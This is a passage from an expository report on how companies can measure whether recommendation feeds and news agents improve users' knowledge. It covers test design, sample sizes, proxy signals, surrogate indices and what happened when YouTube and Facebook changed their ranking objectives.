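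To measure how well users understand a subject, a company has to mark their explanations rather than rely on how far their self-ratings fall after they try to explain it. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues (2023) found that after trying to explain how a zipper works, people also reported knowing less about how snow forms. Explaining seems to make people more modest in general, so a smaller fall does not mean that they know more about the particular subject.

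For Measure W, users could explain step by step how the town would borrow the money and pay it back. Markers who don't know which version of the agent each user had would then check for a few points agreed beforehand, such as who lends the money, where the repayments come from and what happens to tax bills. The wording of the question matters because, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may take "How does this work?" as a question about how to use something. Asking users for reasons to support the measure would not replace asking for an explanation. In an abstract that Kling quotes in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman report that explaining a policy in detail exposed people's illusion of understanding it and moderated their views, while listing reasons for supporting it did neither.

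Transfer questions, which require applying knowledge to a new case, are quicker to mark than written explanations and favour articulate people less. Suppose a neighbouring town needs $12 million for its pipes and has just borrowed the full amount. How much could it still get from the state grant? A user who memorised that the grant covers half the cost will say $6 million, while one who understood the condition will say $0, because the town has already borrowed. A sensible test might therefore give everyone 20 statements and two transfer questions, and ask a few hundred randomly chosen users for written explanations.

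### How many people the test needs

Researchers usually express the effect of a change in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much scores vary across people. If scores on a test have an SD of 20 percentage points, an effect of 0.05 SD raises the average by one percentage point. On a 20-question test, that equals one user in five getting one more answer right.

A study needs enough people to distinguish a real effect from random error. With n people in each group, the typical random error in the difference between the two averages, called the standard error, is √(2/n) standard deviations (SD). Researchers conventionally want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, which requires the effect to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. If the effect is d SD, then d = 2.8 × √(2/n), so each group needs about 15.7/d² people.

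| Effect in SD | Points, if the SD is 20 | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 | about 390 |
| 0.10 | 2 | about 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 1 | about 6,300 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | about 39,000 |

The illusion of explanatory depth is easy to study because it is large. Gaviria and Corredor cite an effect of 0.49 SD, which a study can detect with 64 people per group. A new ranking formula or a better news agent will probably change people's knowledge far less, and halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it.

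Testing participants at the start as well as the end can reduce the number of people a study needs. If first and final scores correlate at r, adjusting for the first score multiplies the required number by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.6, the study needs about 4,000 people instead of 6,300.

Unreliable tests and low take-up also raise the number of people needed. An unreliable test hides part of any real change. Delli Carpini and Keeter's five questions have a reliability of 0.71, which means roughly that 71% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. With a test of that quality, a company would need 6,300/0.71, or about 8,900 people per group, to detect a change of 0.05 SD in real knowledge. Low take-up raises the number far more. If only 44% of users open a new feature, as happened with the guide for breast cancer patients, an effect of 0.05 SD among those who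 open it becomes 0.022 SD across the whole group. Detecting that takes about 32,000 people per group.

The company also needs these sample sizes within each subgroup it wants to draw conclusions about. The specification for Ruth's agent has a target for voters without a college degree. If half of the 6,300 people in each test group were graduates, the test would be too small to detect a gain of 0.05 SD among the rest. A company with a large feed can easily find the extra people, but a start-up with 5,000 users cannot, and would do better to test a few big changes than many small ones.

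### What a null result can rule out

If the difference between the groups is not statistically significant, the result supports the claim that the company's change had no effect on knowledge only if the confidence interval excludes every effect large enough to matter. The confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, for example, the new algorithms had an estimated average effect on news knowledge of −0.024 SD (standard error 0.046), with a 95% interval from about −0.11 to +0.07 SD. An average gain of 0.1 SD is therefore implausible, but a gain or loss of 0.05 SD remains possible.

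With 6,300 people per group, the interval would extend only about 0.035 SD either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero would then rule out a gain of 0.05 SD, but an estimate of 0.02 SD would not. So the company should decide the smallest gain worth having before the test, and conclude that a change failed only if the whole interval falls below that gain. Otherwise, a company wanting to show that its feed does no harm could run a tiny test and truthfully report no significant difference.

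Even a narrow interval applies only to the knowledge tested. The headline test could not have ruled out gains in knowledge of local news, in calibration or in understanding. If most people already know the answers from television, the test provides little evidence about what the product could teach them on subjects that television doesn't cover.

### How the scores can mislead

People taking a test at home can look up the answers, so Angelucci and Prat allowed only 60 seconds for each quiz. But 17% of participants picked too few or too many statements, presumably because they ran out of time, and Angelucci and Prat acknowledge that the limit may make people look less discerning than they are.

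Users of a news agent may ask it the test questions, and the company can check its logs for this. People still need to remember some things that an agent could tell them in seconds. Ruth could have looked up the grant at any time, but she didn't because she had no idea it existed.

Some people give the answer that suits their party, whatever they believe. Two studies cited by Angelucci and Prat found that paying for correct answers reduces this partisan cheerleading, and Angelucci and Prat themselves paid a dollar for each perfect quiz. Payment also gives people more reason to look up the answers, so the quiz needs a time limit. It also helps to balance the statements between the parties. After each quiz, Angelucci and Prat asked how well every statement reflected on the Republican Party, from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). The true statements averaged 2.91 and the journalists'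 false ones 2.92, so neither party's supporters could do well just by choosing the statements they liked.

The first test can itself teach people or draw their attention to certain topics. A user who has answered a question about grants may then ask the agent about them. If this helps both groups equally, the comparison remains fair. But if the new version handles follow-up questions better, its users would benefit more from having taken the test, and the company would overestimate how much the new version helps people who never took one. The company can check for this by giving the first test to a random half of each group. If the new version helps only the people who took the test, its benefit depends partly on the test.

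Drop-out is probably the most serious problem in a long study. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 16,823 people completed the first survey and 3,739 (about 22%) completed the last. At that rate, a company would need to start with about 28,000 people per group to finish with 6,300. Stray and colleagues found that completion rates did not differ noticeably between the groups. This makes the comparison more trustworthy, although the people who stayed may still differ from those who left.

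If the rates differ, the bias can easily exceed the effect. Suppose each group has 1,000 users, of whom half would score 60% and half 40%, and the new version teaches them nothing. Everyone with the old version takes the final test, and they average 50%. In the other group, 200 of the weaker scorers get bored with the new version and leave without taking the test. The remaining 800 average 52.5%. With an SD of 20 points, that is a false gain of 0.125 SD, two and a half times the effect the company was looking for. The company should therefore invite everyone it originally assigned to take the test, including people who have stopped using the product. It should then choose a random sample of those who don't reply and pay them enough to come back.

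## Choosing daily signals and weighting them in a feed's ranking

A knowledge test gives a company one average score per group of users, weeks after the change it wants to judge, but a feed has to rank hundreds of posts every time someone opens it. The team therefore needs proxy signals it can collect daily and predict for each post, and it needs to know how closely each signal tracks what people learn.

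### Asking about a single post

An item-level survey asks a user about one post, for example whether it was informative or worth their time. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop with seven platforms, five of which already used models to predict the answers. Because the platform chooses at random whom to ask, the answers don't come mainly from the few users who do most of the liking and replying, and people who write posts find them harder to manipulate than clicks.

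Survey answers are scarce, however. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Once someone has watched seven seconds or half of a video, Kuaishou may ask beneath it whether they are satisfied with it. The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those produce a click, so fewer than one view in 10,000 yields an answer. Kuaishou gives these answers their own small set of parameters in the ranking model, because the far more numerous clicks and watch times would otherwise overwhelm them.

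Facebook asks some users to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains how a small model then predicts other users' ratings, partly from the main model's predictions of likes, watch time and so on. Users agreed 48.3% of the time when Meta's older rules labelled a video a match, compared with 63.2% for the survey model.

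The wording of a question can change what it measures. Workshop participants often got quite different answers when they asked users whether a post angered them than when they asked whether it would anger other people. They also found that nearly everyone picks 4 or 5 on five-point scales. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives as answers, up to "absolutely outstanding".

Neither Kuaishou nor Meta asks users whether they learned anything, and a viewer can be satisfied with a video that misleads them. Asking "Was this informative?" comes closer, but it still measures a feeling, and the people who read only one side of the school-merger debate also felt adequately informed. A company could measure knowledge directly by asking a small sample of users a factual question about a post the day after they saw it, but it would get even fewer answers.

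Companies also tend to check their surveys against behaviour, which is the wrong standard. Li and colleagues validated theirs by showing that satisfied viewers engaged with a video more than they usually did, and dissatisfied viewers less. This is evidence that people weren't answering at random, but a survey that always agreed with behaviour would be useless, since the company already has the behavioural data. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) instead used questionnaire answers to measure how much a ranking averaged from several behavioural predictions differs from what users say satisfies them.

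### Asking about the past month

A user-level survey asks about the product as a whole. The best-known public example that touches on learning is the *Social Media Index* (2023) from the University of Southern California's Neely Center, which follows a nationally representative panel, with a sample of 1,965. It asks panel members who use a service whether, in the past 28 days, the service affected them negatively, showed them something bad for the world, or gave them a meaningful connection with others. A fourth question asks whether they "learned something that was useful or that helped you understand something important".

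Motyl reports in *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* that by January 2025, 50.9% of YouTube's users said they had learned something on the platform. Reddit had risen almost 20 points in two years and was statistically tied with YouTube. In *Has social media become more (or less) informative in the last year?*, the things people said they had learned about included news and politics, but also cooking, woodworking, how to install a wig and how to recognise safe mushrooms.

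This breadth suits a definition of informedness that includes people's own lives. But nobody checks the answers, so someone who picked up a wrong rule about mushrooms would also say they had learned something useful. People with college degrees and high incomes report learning more often than others, so a service can score well because of who uses it. The panel is also small for judging any one service. About 15.5% of US adults use Reddit, so a sample of this size would include about 305 of them, giving a margin of error of nearly six points.

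A company could put the same question to its own users in an A/B test. If half of them normally say yes, detecting a rise to 51% (an effect of 0.02 SD) takes about 39,000 people per group. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking seldom measurably move broad attitudes. They also report that one platform recommended asking about the latest session instead, as a compromise between asking about a single post and asking about a whole month.

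User-level surveys matter most for people who generate little other data. The POPROX team, which runs a news recommender for research, relies on them to hear from "passive" readers. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes how the team keeps the surveys short by taking one question from each established scale and rotating the topics weekly.

### Scoring the post instead of the reader's reaction

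A quality metric is a score for the post itself, the same for every viewer. Google pays people to rate search results against written guidelines, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Raters can look things up, so a quality score, unlike a survey of readers, can reflect accuracy that readers often cannot judge for themselves.

Language models have made such scores much cheaper to produce. In earlier work on societal objective functions, Jia and colleagues turned a definition from political science into instructions for a model, which scored posts for anti-democratic attitudes. Its scores correlated at 0.75 with those of human coders. A team could write similar instructions for "explains how something works" or "gives the main argument on each side".

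A quality score does not depend on what the reader already knows. A clear guide to voter registration gets the same high score whether the reader registered yesterday or never has. Quality also tends to compete with engagement. Many workshop participants had found negative correlations between the two, and some had found stronger ones for politics and health. A quality term will therefore reduce engagement most on the subjects where accuracy matters most.

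Another way to score a post is by who approves of it. Suppose 90% of the left-leaning users who see post A approve of it and 20% of the right-leaning ones do, while post B gets 50% and 45%. Post A ranks higher on average approval, 55% to 47.5%. If the platform uses the lower of the two figures instead, B ranks higher, 45% to 20%. Researchers call this bridging-based ranking. Twitter used a version of it to choose which user-written corrections to display beneath tweets, and its researchers found that notes with support from both sides did better at correcting false information. An internal Facebook study also found that comments with a politically mixed following were of much higher quality.

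Still, bridging selects for agreement, which only partly overlaps with truth. It would favor a misconception that both sides share, or an uninformative post that both sides like, such as a photograph of a dog. It may also reject a fact that is awkward for one side. For example, supporters of Measure W, the water-pipe vote in Ruth's town, would have little reason to approve of a post pointing out that borrowing now rules out a state grant. Bridging probably works best where people are already judging accuracy, as the writers and raters of corrections are, and worst as a general measure of what deserves attention.

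### What users' actions reveal

User controls, such as "see less like this" or blocking a topic, are appealing signals because people use them deliberately, but very few people do. Most platforms at the workshop put the share in the single digits of percent. Defaults also strongly affect what people choose. According to a Meta document, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, whereas 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Some people also misuse controls to attack opponents, for instance by coordinating to report their posts, so some platforms cap the controls' effect.

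A button that users rarely click can still help a company interpret their more common actions. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treated the value of a Twitter notification as a hidden yes-or-no variable that influences everything a user does with it. They needed one action whose meaning they were sure of, which they called an anchor, and chose "See less often", assuming that nobody clicks it on a notification they value.

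They also had to specify which actions depend on which. The model then estimated from three days of data how likely a user was to value a notification after each action, starting from an assumed 50%. A click raised the probability to 65%, following a link to 84% and replying to 93%. In a first version, a click had wrongly lowered the probability to 32% because the model didn't account for people often opening a notification before deciding they want fewer like it.

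This method spares a company from setting dozens of weights by hand, but the anchor determines what "value" means. Here it means roughly that the user wasn't annoyed, which doesn't show that they learned anything. A team could keep the mathematics and use a different anchor, such as whether the user can correctly answer a question the next day that hardly anyone gets right without having read the post.

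Actions can also mislead because people do things they would rather not do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. Refilling a bowl of salad would be good hosting, but the guest may have been hoping someone would take the chips away.

Their model divides the user into a deliberate self and an impulsive one. The deliberate self gets an average value v from each post, gives up W by not doing something else, and after each post still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self carries on to the next post with probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content. On average, for someone who uses the platform at all:

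Posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

When v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.9 and p = 0, the user reads 10 posts and gains 5 units of benefit. If the platform makes its content more moreish, raising p to 0.8, the user reads 14 posts but gains only 1 unit. If it instead holds the deliberate self's interest for longer, raising q to about 0.93 and leaving p at zero, the user also reads 14 posts but gains 7 units. The platform sees the same session length in both cases. If it keeps increasing moreishness, engagement rises until p passes five-sixths, when the benefit turns negative and the user quits.

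The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, but it still fails because it cannot tell from session length which kind of content it has. It needs outside information, such as a survey, to find out. But the model only accounts for what users want on reflection, which may be jokes, and has no term for whether a post is true.

### Putting the signals into the formula

A feed can use any of these signals by adding terms to its ranking formula:

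S = Σ wₖpₖ + w_q·q + w_s·s

The first part is the usual weighted sum of predicted actions. q is a quality score between 0 and 1, and s is the predicted probability that this viewer would call the post informative. q and s each have their own weight.

Suppose two posts about Measure W compete for the top of a neighbour's feed. One is the town clerk's explanation of the costs, and the other is an angry post about the council. Throughout this example, a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10.

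| | Clerk's explanation | Angry post |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a like | 6% | 10% |
| Predicted chance of a reply | 1% | 4% |
| Quality score | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Predicted chance of "informative" | 60% | 40% |
| Engagement part of the score | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Total with w_q = 0.2 and w_s = 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Total with w_q = 0.4 and w_s = 1.0 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The angry post ranks first under the first set of weights, even though the formula includes both new terms, but the explanation narrowly outranks it under the second set. The explanation needs both terms to get there, because the angry post starts 0.34 ahead and each term offsets only 0.20 of that.

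The survey weight has to be large because predicted survey answers don't vary much. If half of all answers are "yes", and a well-calibrated model's predictions correlate at 0.2 with the answers, then the predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.1. About two-thirds of posts would get a prediction between 40% and 60%. A term's influence depends on both its weight and how much it varies from post to post, so a company could announce a large weight on informativeness and hardly change the order of posts.

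### How much a weak signal can deliver

One platform at the workshop said a correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers was typical, although better results were possible in some cases. Several platforms added that the same model could work better for some subjects than for others, such as cats and politics.

Suppose that a signal and the true value of posts are jointly normal, and that both are measured in standard deviations (SD) from their averages. With a correlation of r, a post whose signal is x SD above average has an expected true value r × x SD above average. The top tenth of posts by signal have an average signal of 1.75 SD, so picking them would raise average true value by 1.75 SD if the signal were perfect. With a correlation of 0.2, it would raise it by 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35 SD, and about 64 of every 100 chosen posts would be better than average, compared with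 50 for posts picked at random.

That is a fifth of what is possible, but it applies to every screen the feed fills. A feed with many candidates can also select more strictly, and picking the top 1% would yield about 0.53 SD. And 0.2 may understate how well the model works, because a person might answer the same question differently tomorrow, and no model can predict that noise.

The gain in knowledge is likely to be much smaller, however, because "true value" in this calculation is only the user's survey answer. Suppose calling a post informative correlates at 0.3 with learning something from it, and the prediction is related to learning only through that answer. The correlation between prediction and learning is then 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and picking the top tenth raises learning by about 0.1 SD per post. Improving the survey question might therefore increase learning as much as improving the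 prediction model.

Combining signals also helps if their errors differ. Four signals with unrelated errors, each correlating at 0.2 with true value, would together correlate at about 0.38 and raise the gain to 0.66 SD. But a survey model like Meta's uses predicted engagement as an input, so it probably shares many of the engagement terms' errors. A quality score from someone who has checked the facts is more likely to add new information.

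### Wishes, variety and gaps in knowledge

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) came close to testing what a feed would look like if perfect surveys let it rank by exactly what users say they want. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest from accounts the user followed. For every tweet, they asked whether the user wanted to see others like it.

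Users liked Twitter's selection slightly better than the chronological one, by 0.06 SD, but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 SD. The researchers then re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's answers. The new top ten had less anger and partisanship than Twitter's. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same.

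A feed that followed Ruth's stated wishes might spare her the insults but also hide the reasons her neighbours are voting no. Milli and colleagues had only about twenty tweets per person to work with, half of them chosen for engagement, so civil posts from the other side may have been missing. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they avoided the increase in one-sidedness. Still, giving people what they say they want is a different goal from informing them, and on politics the two may conflict.

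News organisations have more often tried to guarantee variety. *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates* (Verachtert, Falk and Bauer, 2026) describes work with the Dutch news site NU.nl, whose editors feared that personalisation would narrow what readers saw. The main method represents each article's text as a list of numbers, calculates how similar every pair of articles is, and repeatedly removes the article that most resembles the rest. The researchers judged the result by the similarity of the remaining articles, by clicks, and by how varied and relevant readers found the list.

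None of them measures knowledge, and textual variety can even work against it. An article for Measure W and an article against it share most of their vocabulary, so a method like this could discard one as a near-duplicate and replace it with a football report. The authors acknowledge that researchers use "diversity" for several different ideas. For a voter, the useful one is variety of arguments about the same question. Heitz and colleagues similarly argue that when a recommender has civic aims, its success at a goal such as knowledge may not show up in engagement at all.

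*Alexandria* is a browser extension that re-ranks X's feed by the values its user selects from a library of 78, all taken from the research literature. A language model can detect each value in posts. Someone who wants to learn can select values close to learning, but the software scores only the posts and doesn't measure what the user knows, so it may keep showing excellent explanations of things they already understand.

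Of these approaches, only *News & Learning*, a Harvard project, aims directly at knowledge. It proposes a recommender that assesses what each reader knows, finds the gaps and suggests articles to fill them. In the simplest version, an article's score would be the chance that the reader doesn't yet know its main fact, times the chance that they would learn it from the article. If Ruth is 95% likely to know what Measure W costs, and an article on the cost would teach 60% of those who don't, it scores 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. If she is 10% likely to know about the grant, and an article on it is harder to follow and would teach only 40% of those who don't, it scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

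The project is a plan without results, and it would be hard to carry out. The feed would need an estimate of what every user knows about every story, and most people will not take quizzes to provide one. It might infer some of this from what they have read and how similar users did on tests. Someone would also have to decide which gaps in knowledge matter, or the feed would show people unimportant facts just because they don't know them.

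### Checking a proxy against the knowledge test

A proxy can correlate with knowledge even if raising the proxy doesn't raise knowledge. For example, people who were already interested in politics before they opened the app may both rate more posts as informative and score higher on tests. To find out whether the proxy is useful, a company has to run an experiment that changes it and see whether test scores change with it.

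A company could randomly assign users to three groups whose feeds give weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 to the prediction that a user will rate a post "informative". It would record how many posts each group rated informative over two months, then give everyone a knowledge test. Suppose the highest weight raises ratings by 0.20 SD and test scores by 0.05 SD. An increase of 1 SD in ratings would then correspond to an increase of about 0.25 SD in knowledge. With 6,300 people per group, the company would have a reasonable chance of detecting the 0.05 SD difference in test scores.

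One such experiment isn't enough, because the company may later raise the proxy by other means. Suppose it favours posts with charts and confident headlines, and ratings again rise by 0.20 SD but test scores don't change. The first result would then have reflected the particular posts that the new weight promoted, rather than a general link between ratings and learning. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a workshop with staff from 15 platforms, gives an example from retention. If a company finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, it can raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but doing so destroys the link between the two.

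Companies cannot wait two months for every launch, so many use a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the delayed outcome from several early signals. The company first takes users for whom it has both early signals and later test scores, and fits a formula such as:

Predicted score = 40 + 20 × (share of posts rated informative) + 15 × (average quality score)

In a new two-week experiment, the developer applies the formula to both groups and compares the averages. If the new version raises the share rated informative from 0.50 to 0.54 and average quality from 0.40 to 0.42, the predicted gain on the test is 20 × 0.04 + 15 × 0.02 = 1.1 percentage points.

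*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three conditions for this to work. Assignment in the new experiment must be as good as random, which an A/B test ensures. The early signals must capture the change's whole effect on the final score, which they won't if, say, the new version adds summaries that people learn from but never rate. The relation between signals and scores must also be the same in the new experiment as in the old data. Milli, Belli and Hardt mention a likely violation of this last condition at Twitter, where watching a video presumably meant less once videos began to play automatically.

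The politically interested users also distort the formula if the company fits it to ordinary usage data. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that hidden differences between users can make an index overstate long-term effects and even predict a gain where the true effect is a loss, which researchers call the surrogate paradox. Sigerson and colleagues therefore prefer formulas learned from past experiments, but these need at least as many long experiments as there are signals, and few companies have run that many.

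Chance errors can also create a false link between proxy and outcome. If one group happens to contain more news enthusiasts, its ratings and test scores will both be higher, and across dozens of small experiments the two will seem to move together even if none of the tested changes had any effect. To avoid this, researchers can split each experiment's users at random and estimate the effect on ratings from one half and the effect on test scores from the other, so that the two estimates don't share the same chance errors.

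When the conditions hold reasonably well, early signals can predict long-term results accurately. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) re-examined 200 A/B tests at Netflix and found that an index using 14 days of data led to the same statistical conclusion as the actual result at day 63 about 95% of the time. The index was less good at identifying changes worth launching, finding 79% of them by one measure and 65% by another. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that after the first month, index-based estimates of a treatment's effect were indistinguishable from those using actual revenue over 18 months.

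Both studies predicted business outcomes from early readings of much the same thing. Netflix predicted a measure at nine weeks from the first two weeks of the same measure, and workshop participants agreed that such a simple index is often hard to beat. The equivalent for knowledge is a short quiz after two weeks, given to a random sample of users in each experiment. The quiz would cost more than counting clicks, but it would probably predict the later test better than any combination of ratings and clicks. It would also show fairly quickly if either of those signals had stopped predicting knowledge.

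The company would still have to run the full test from time to time. According to Sigerson and colleagues, changes rarely help in the short run and harm in the long run, or the reverse, but changes to quality signals are among the main exceptions. Facebook's ranking terms against clickbait were one example. When a team adds quality terms to a feed, early results are therefore more likely to point in the wrong direction than they are for most other changes.

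## What happened when feeds changed their objective

Until 2012, YouTube's recommendations rewarded clicks. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on several promising titles and find only fans talking about it in their bedrooms, yet each click counted in the video's favour. When YouTube added watch time to its ranking that year, views immediately fell by 20%, according to the company. Retention rose only later, so a company that judged the change by its first two weeks of views would have cancelled it.

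Other feeds have changed their objectives since then, in one case explicitly to inform people. The results from the platforms cover how much people used the product, what they saw and what they thought of it. Evidence about knowledge comes from experiments by academics, who have mostly had to work with blunter changes.

### How short and long tests disagree

In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's home pages and began to rank them lower. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of a holdout group after three months. YouTube puts the gain at 0.5% over two and a half months. Facebook's long test of a feed with fewer quality terms showed the opposite pattern, an early gain followed by a loss, and the terms against clickbait and "ad farms" mattered most.

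| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube adds watch time to its ranking | Views down 20% at once | Retention up |
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Up 0.5% over two and a half months |
| Facebook drops quality terms for some users | Posts seen up about 0.4% after a month | Activity down after two years |
| Facebook gives some users a semi-chronological feed | Time spent down 3% after ten days (2018) | Down 20% over three months (2020) |

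Unlike in the other cases, the early result for the semi-chronological feeds had the right sign but was far too small. That row combines two experiments, which may have differed in other ways, although time spent was still falling when the 2018 test ended.

A likely reason for these reversals is that people react to a change in ranking at two speeds. A lurid title wins a click today, but it takes weeks of disappointing evenings before someone opens the app less often. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust. A simple model of the effect after t weeks is:

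Effect(t) = −a + b(1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here a is the immediate loss, b is the gain that builds up as people return more often, and τ is how slowly habits change. If τ is six weeks, YouTube's two figures imply an immediate loss of about 1.4% and an eventual gain of about 2.2%. The net effect would then be −0.7% after two weeks, reach zero just before week six and settle at about +0.9%. The six weeks are an assumption, and two data points are too few to test the curve. But the model shows why adding more users to a launch test would not help, since it would only make the company more certain of the −0.7%.

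The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), written by a group of experts, recommends that platforms exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the aggregated results and accept independent audits. A year would have been more than enough for YouTube's tabloid test, but it may not have been enough for Facebook's, because the reversal came sometime between one month and two years.

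These cases may also overstate the benefits of quality changes, because companies like to talk about the times when restraint paid off and are less likely to write about a quality term that kept losing users after the first month. The cases also don't show that engagement ranking itself drives people away. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) notes that engagement ranking consistently retains more users in the long run than a chronological feed.

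### What platforms did about informing people

Watch time still measures retention, and YouTube eventually found it inadequate too. It now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, trains a model to predict everyone else's ratings, and counts only time spent on four- and five-star videos as "valued watchtime". For news, human evaluators judge how authoritative a channel or video is, and a model extends their judgements to the rest of the site. YouTube does not rely on valued watchtime there because, as the company points out, someone may be very satisfied by a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

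In 2019 YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules and include much misinformation. US watch time on these videos fell by 70% when they were recommended from channels the viewer didn't subscribe to, but YouTube gives no figures for what viewers believed afterwards. Fortune (2019) reported that the company was working on another metric, called "quality watch time", and had not yet decided how it would work. The choice mattered for more than ranking because YouTube also uses such metrics to decide how it pays staff.

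Facebook tried to rank by informativeness directly. *Showing You More Personally Informative Stories* (Xu, Lada and Kant, 2016) announced a signal based on people's ratings of the stories in their own feeds, from one ("really not informative") to five ("really informative"). The feed combined predicted ratings with the usual signs of relevance, such as clicks and comments. People could count anything they found informative, including a recipe, a film review or a story about a favourite celebrity.

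This definition lets people decide for themselves what is worth knowing, but it provides no way to mark down a false story that readers find informative. The announcement gives no results for users. It says most Facebook Page owners should expect no significant change in distribution, which suggests that the new signal had a modest weight.

Seventeen months later, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that he was changing the goal he gave Facebook's product teams from "helping you find relevant content" to helping people have "more meaningful social interactions", as Fortune (2018) reported. The new goal was not to inform people. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) explained that the feed would favour posts that spark conversations. Because space in the feed is limited, it would also show less from publishers, according to Nieman Lab (2018), and publishers whose posts drew few comments could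 lose the most. People tend to read posts such as a careful explanation of a town budget without commenting on them.

Facebook tested this change by comparing users who got it with holdout groups who didn't. Cunningham and colleagues found that the share of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%, and that a survey of 100,000 people showed no difference in well-being between users with the change and a group that went without it for six months. Other measures, such as whether the feed seemed relevant, changed little or not at all.

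Facebook use fell before this change, so the fall can't be credited to it. Facebook (2018) said it had cut time on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day in the last quarter of 2017, partly by showing fewer viral videos. WGBH (2018) put the fall at about 5%, which works out at about two minutes a day for each daily user. The number of daily users rose slightly over the same period, from 1.37 to 1.4 billion. That is encouraging, but without a holdout group nobody can say how many there would have been without the cut.

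The Facebook result closest to showing that people were better informed came from using negative feedback. Although people use negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, in 2022 Facebook trained a model on such feedback, including clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and used its predictions of dislike in ranking. Survey ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3% relative to a control group, "leads to useful political discussions" by 4.3% and "helps to understand political issues" by 3.9%. Viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

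If the 3.9% is a relative increase and 40 in every 100 posts had previously passed, about 41.6 would pass afterwards. The gain is small, but it came from a button that already existed, and it suggests that posts people would happily lose are displacing some useful political posts. However, the survey recorded only whether readers felt that a post helped them understand, so the 3.9% is a reason to run a knowledge test but can't replace one.

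Facebook has also changed how it ranks political posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, adding predictions of whether users would rate a political post "worth your time" to the ranking cut views of misinformation by 12%. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also ranked political and health content differently.

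### Removing the ranking, or the whole feed

Before the 2020 US election, Meta let academics test whether people become better informed when their feeds stop ranking posts by engagement. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. Political knowledge did not change significantly on either platform. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, while the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% and 20%, respectively.

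The results do not clearly show that engagement ranking is to blame. The ranking also took quality into account, so removing it removed that too, which probably explains much of the rise in untrustworthy content. People also spent less time on the worse feed, so the effects of less use and lower quality may have partly cancelled out. The experiment compared Facebook's existing ranking with almost none, so it is weak evidence about a feed built to inform people.

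In a companion experiment, also published in 2023, Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Participants saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and their knowledge of the news fell. Reshares carry a good deal of ordinary news to people who would not otherwise see it, though they partly deserve their bad reputation among people who work on feed quality.

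*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier et al., 2026) reports an experiment that switched users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. It mainly measured engagement and political opinions, not knowledge. Moving people onto the algorithmic feed shifted some of their opinions in a conservative direction, while moving people off it had no comparable effect. One reason seems to be that people on the algorithmic feed had started following conservative activists and kept following them after it was switched off. A feed's objective can therefore change which accounts people follow, and that change can outlast the objective. A test that switches ranking off for a few weeks will miss such lasting effects.

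Other researchers removed the feed. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day. Participants became less polarised and slightly happier. They also followed political news less, did worse on factual questions about recent events, and scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on an overall index of news knowledge.

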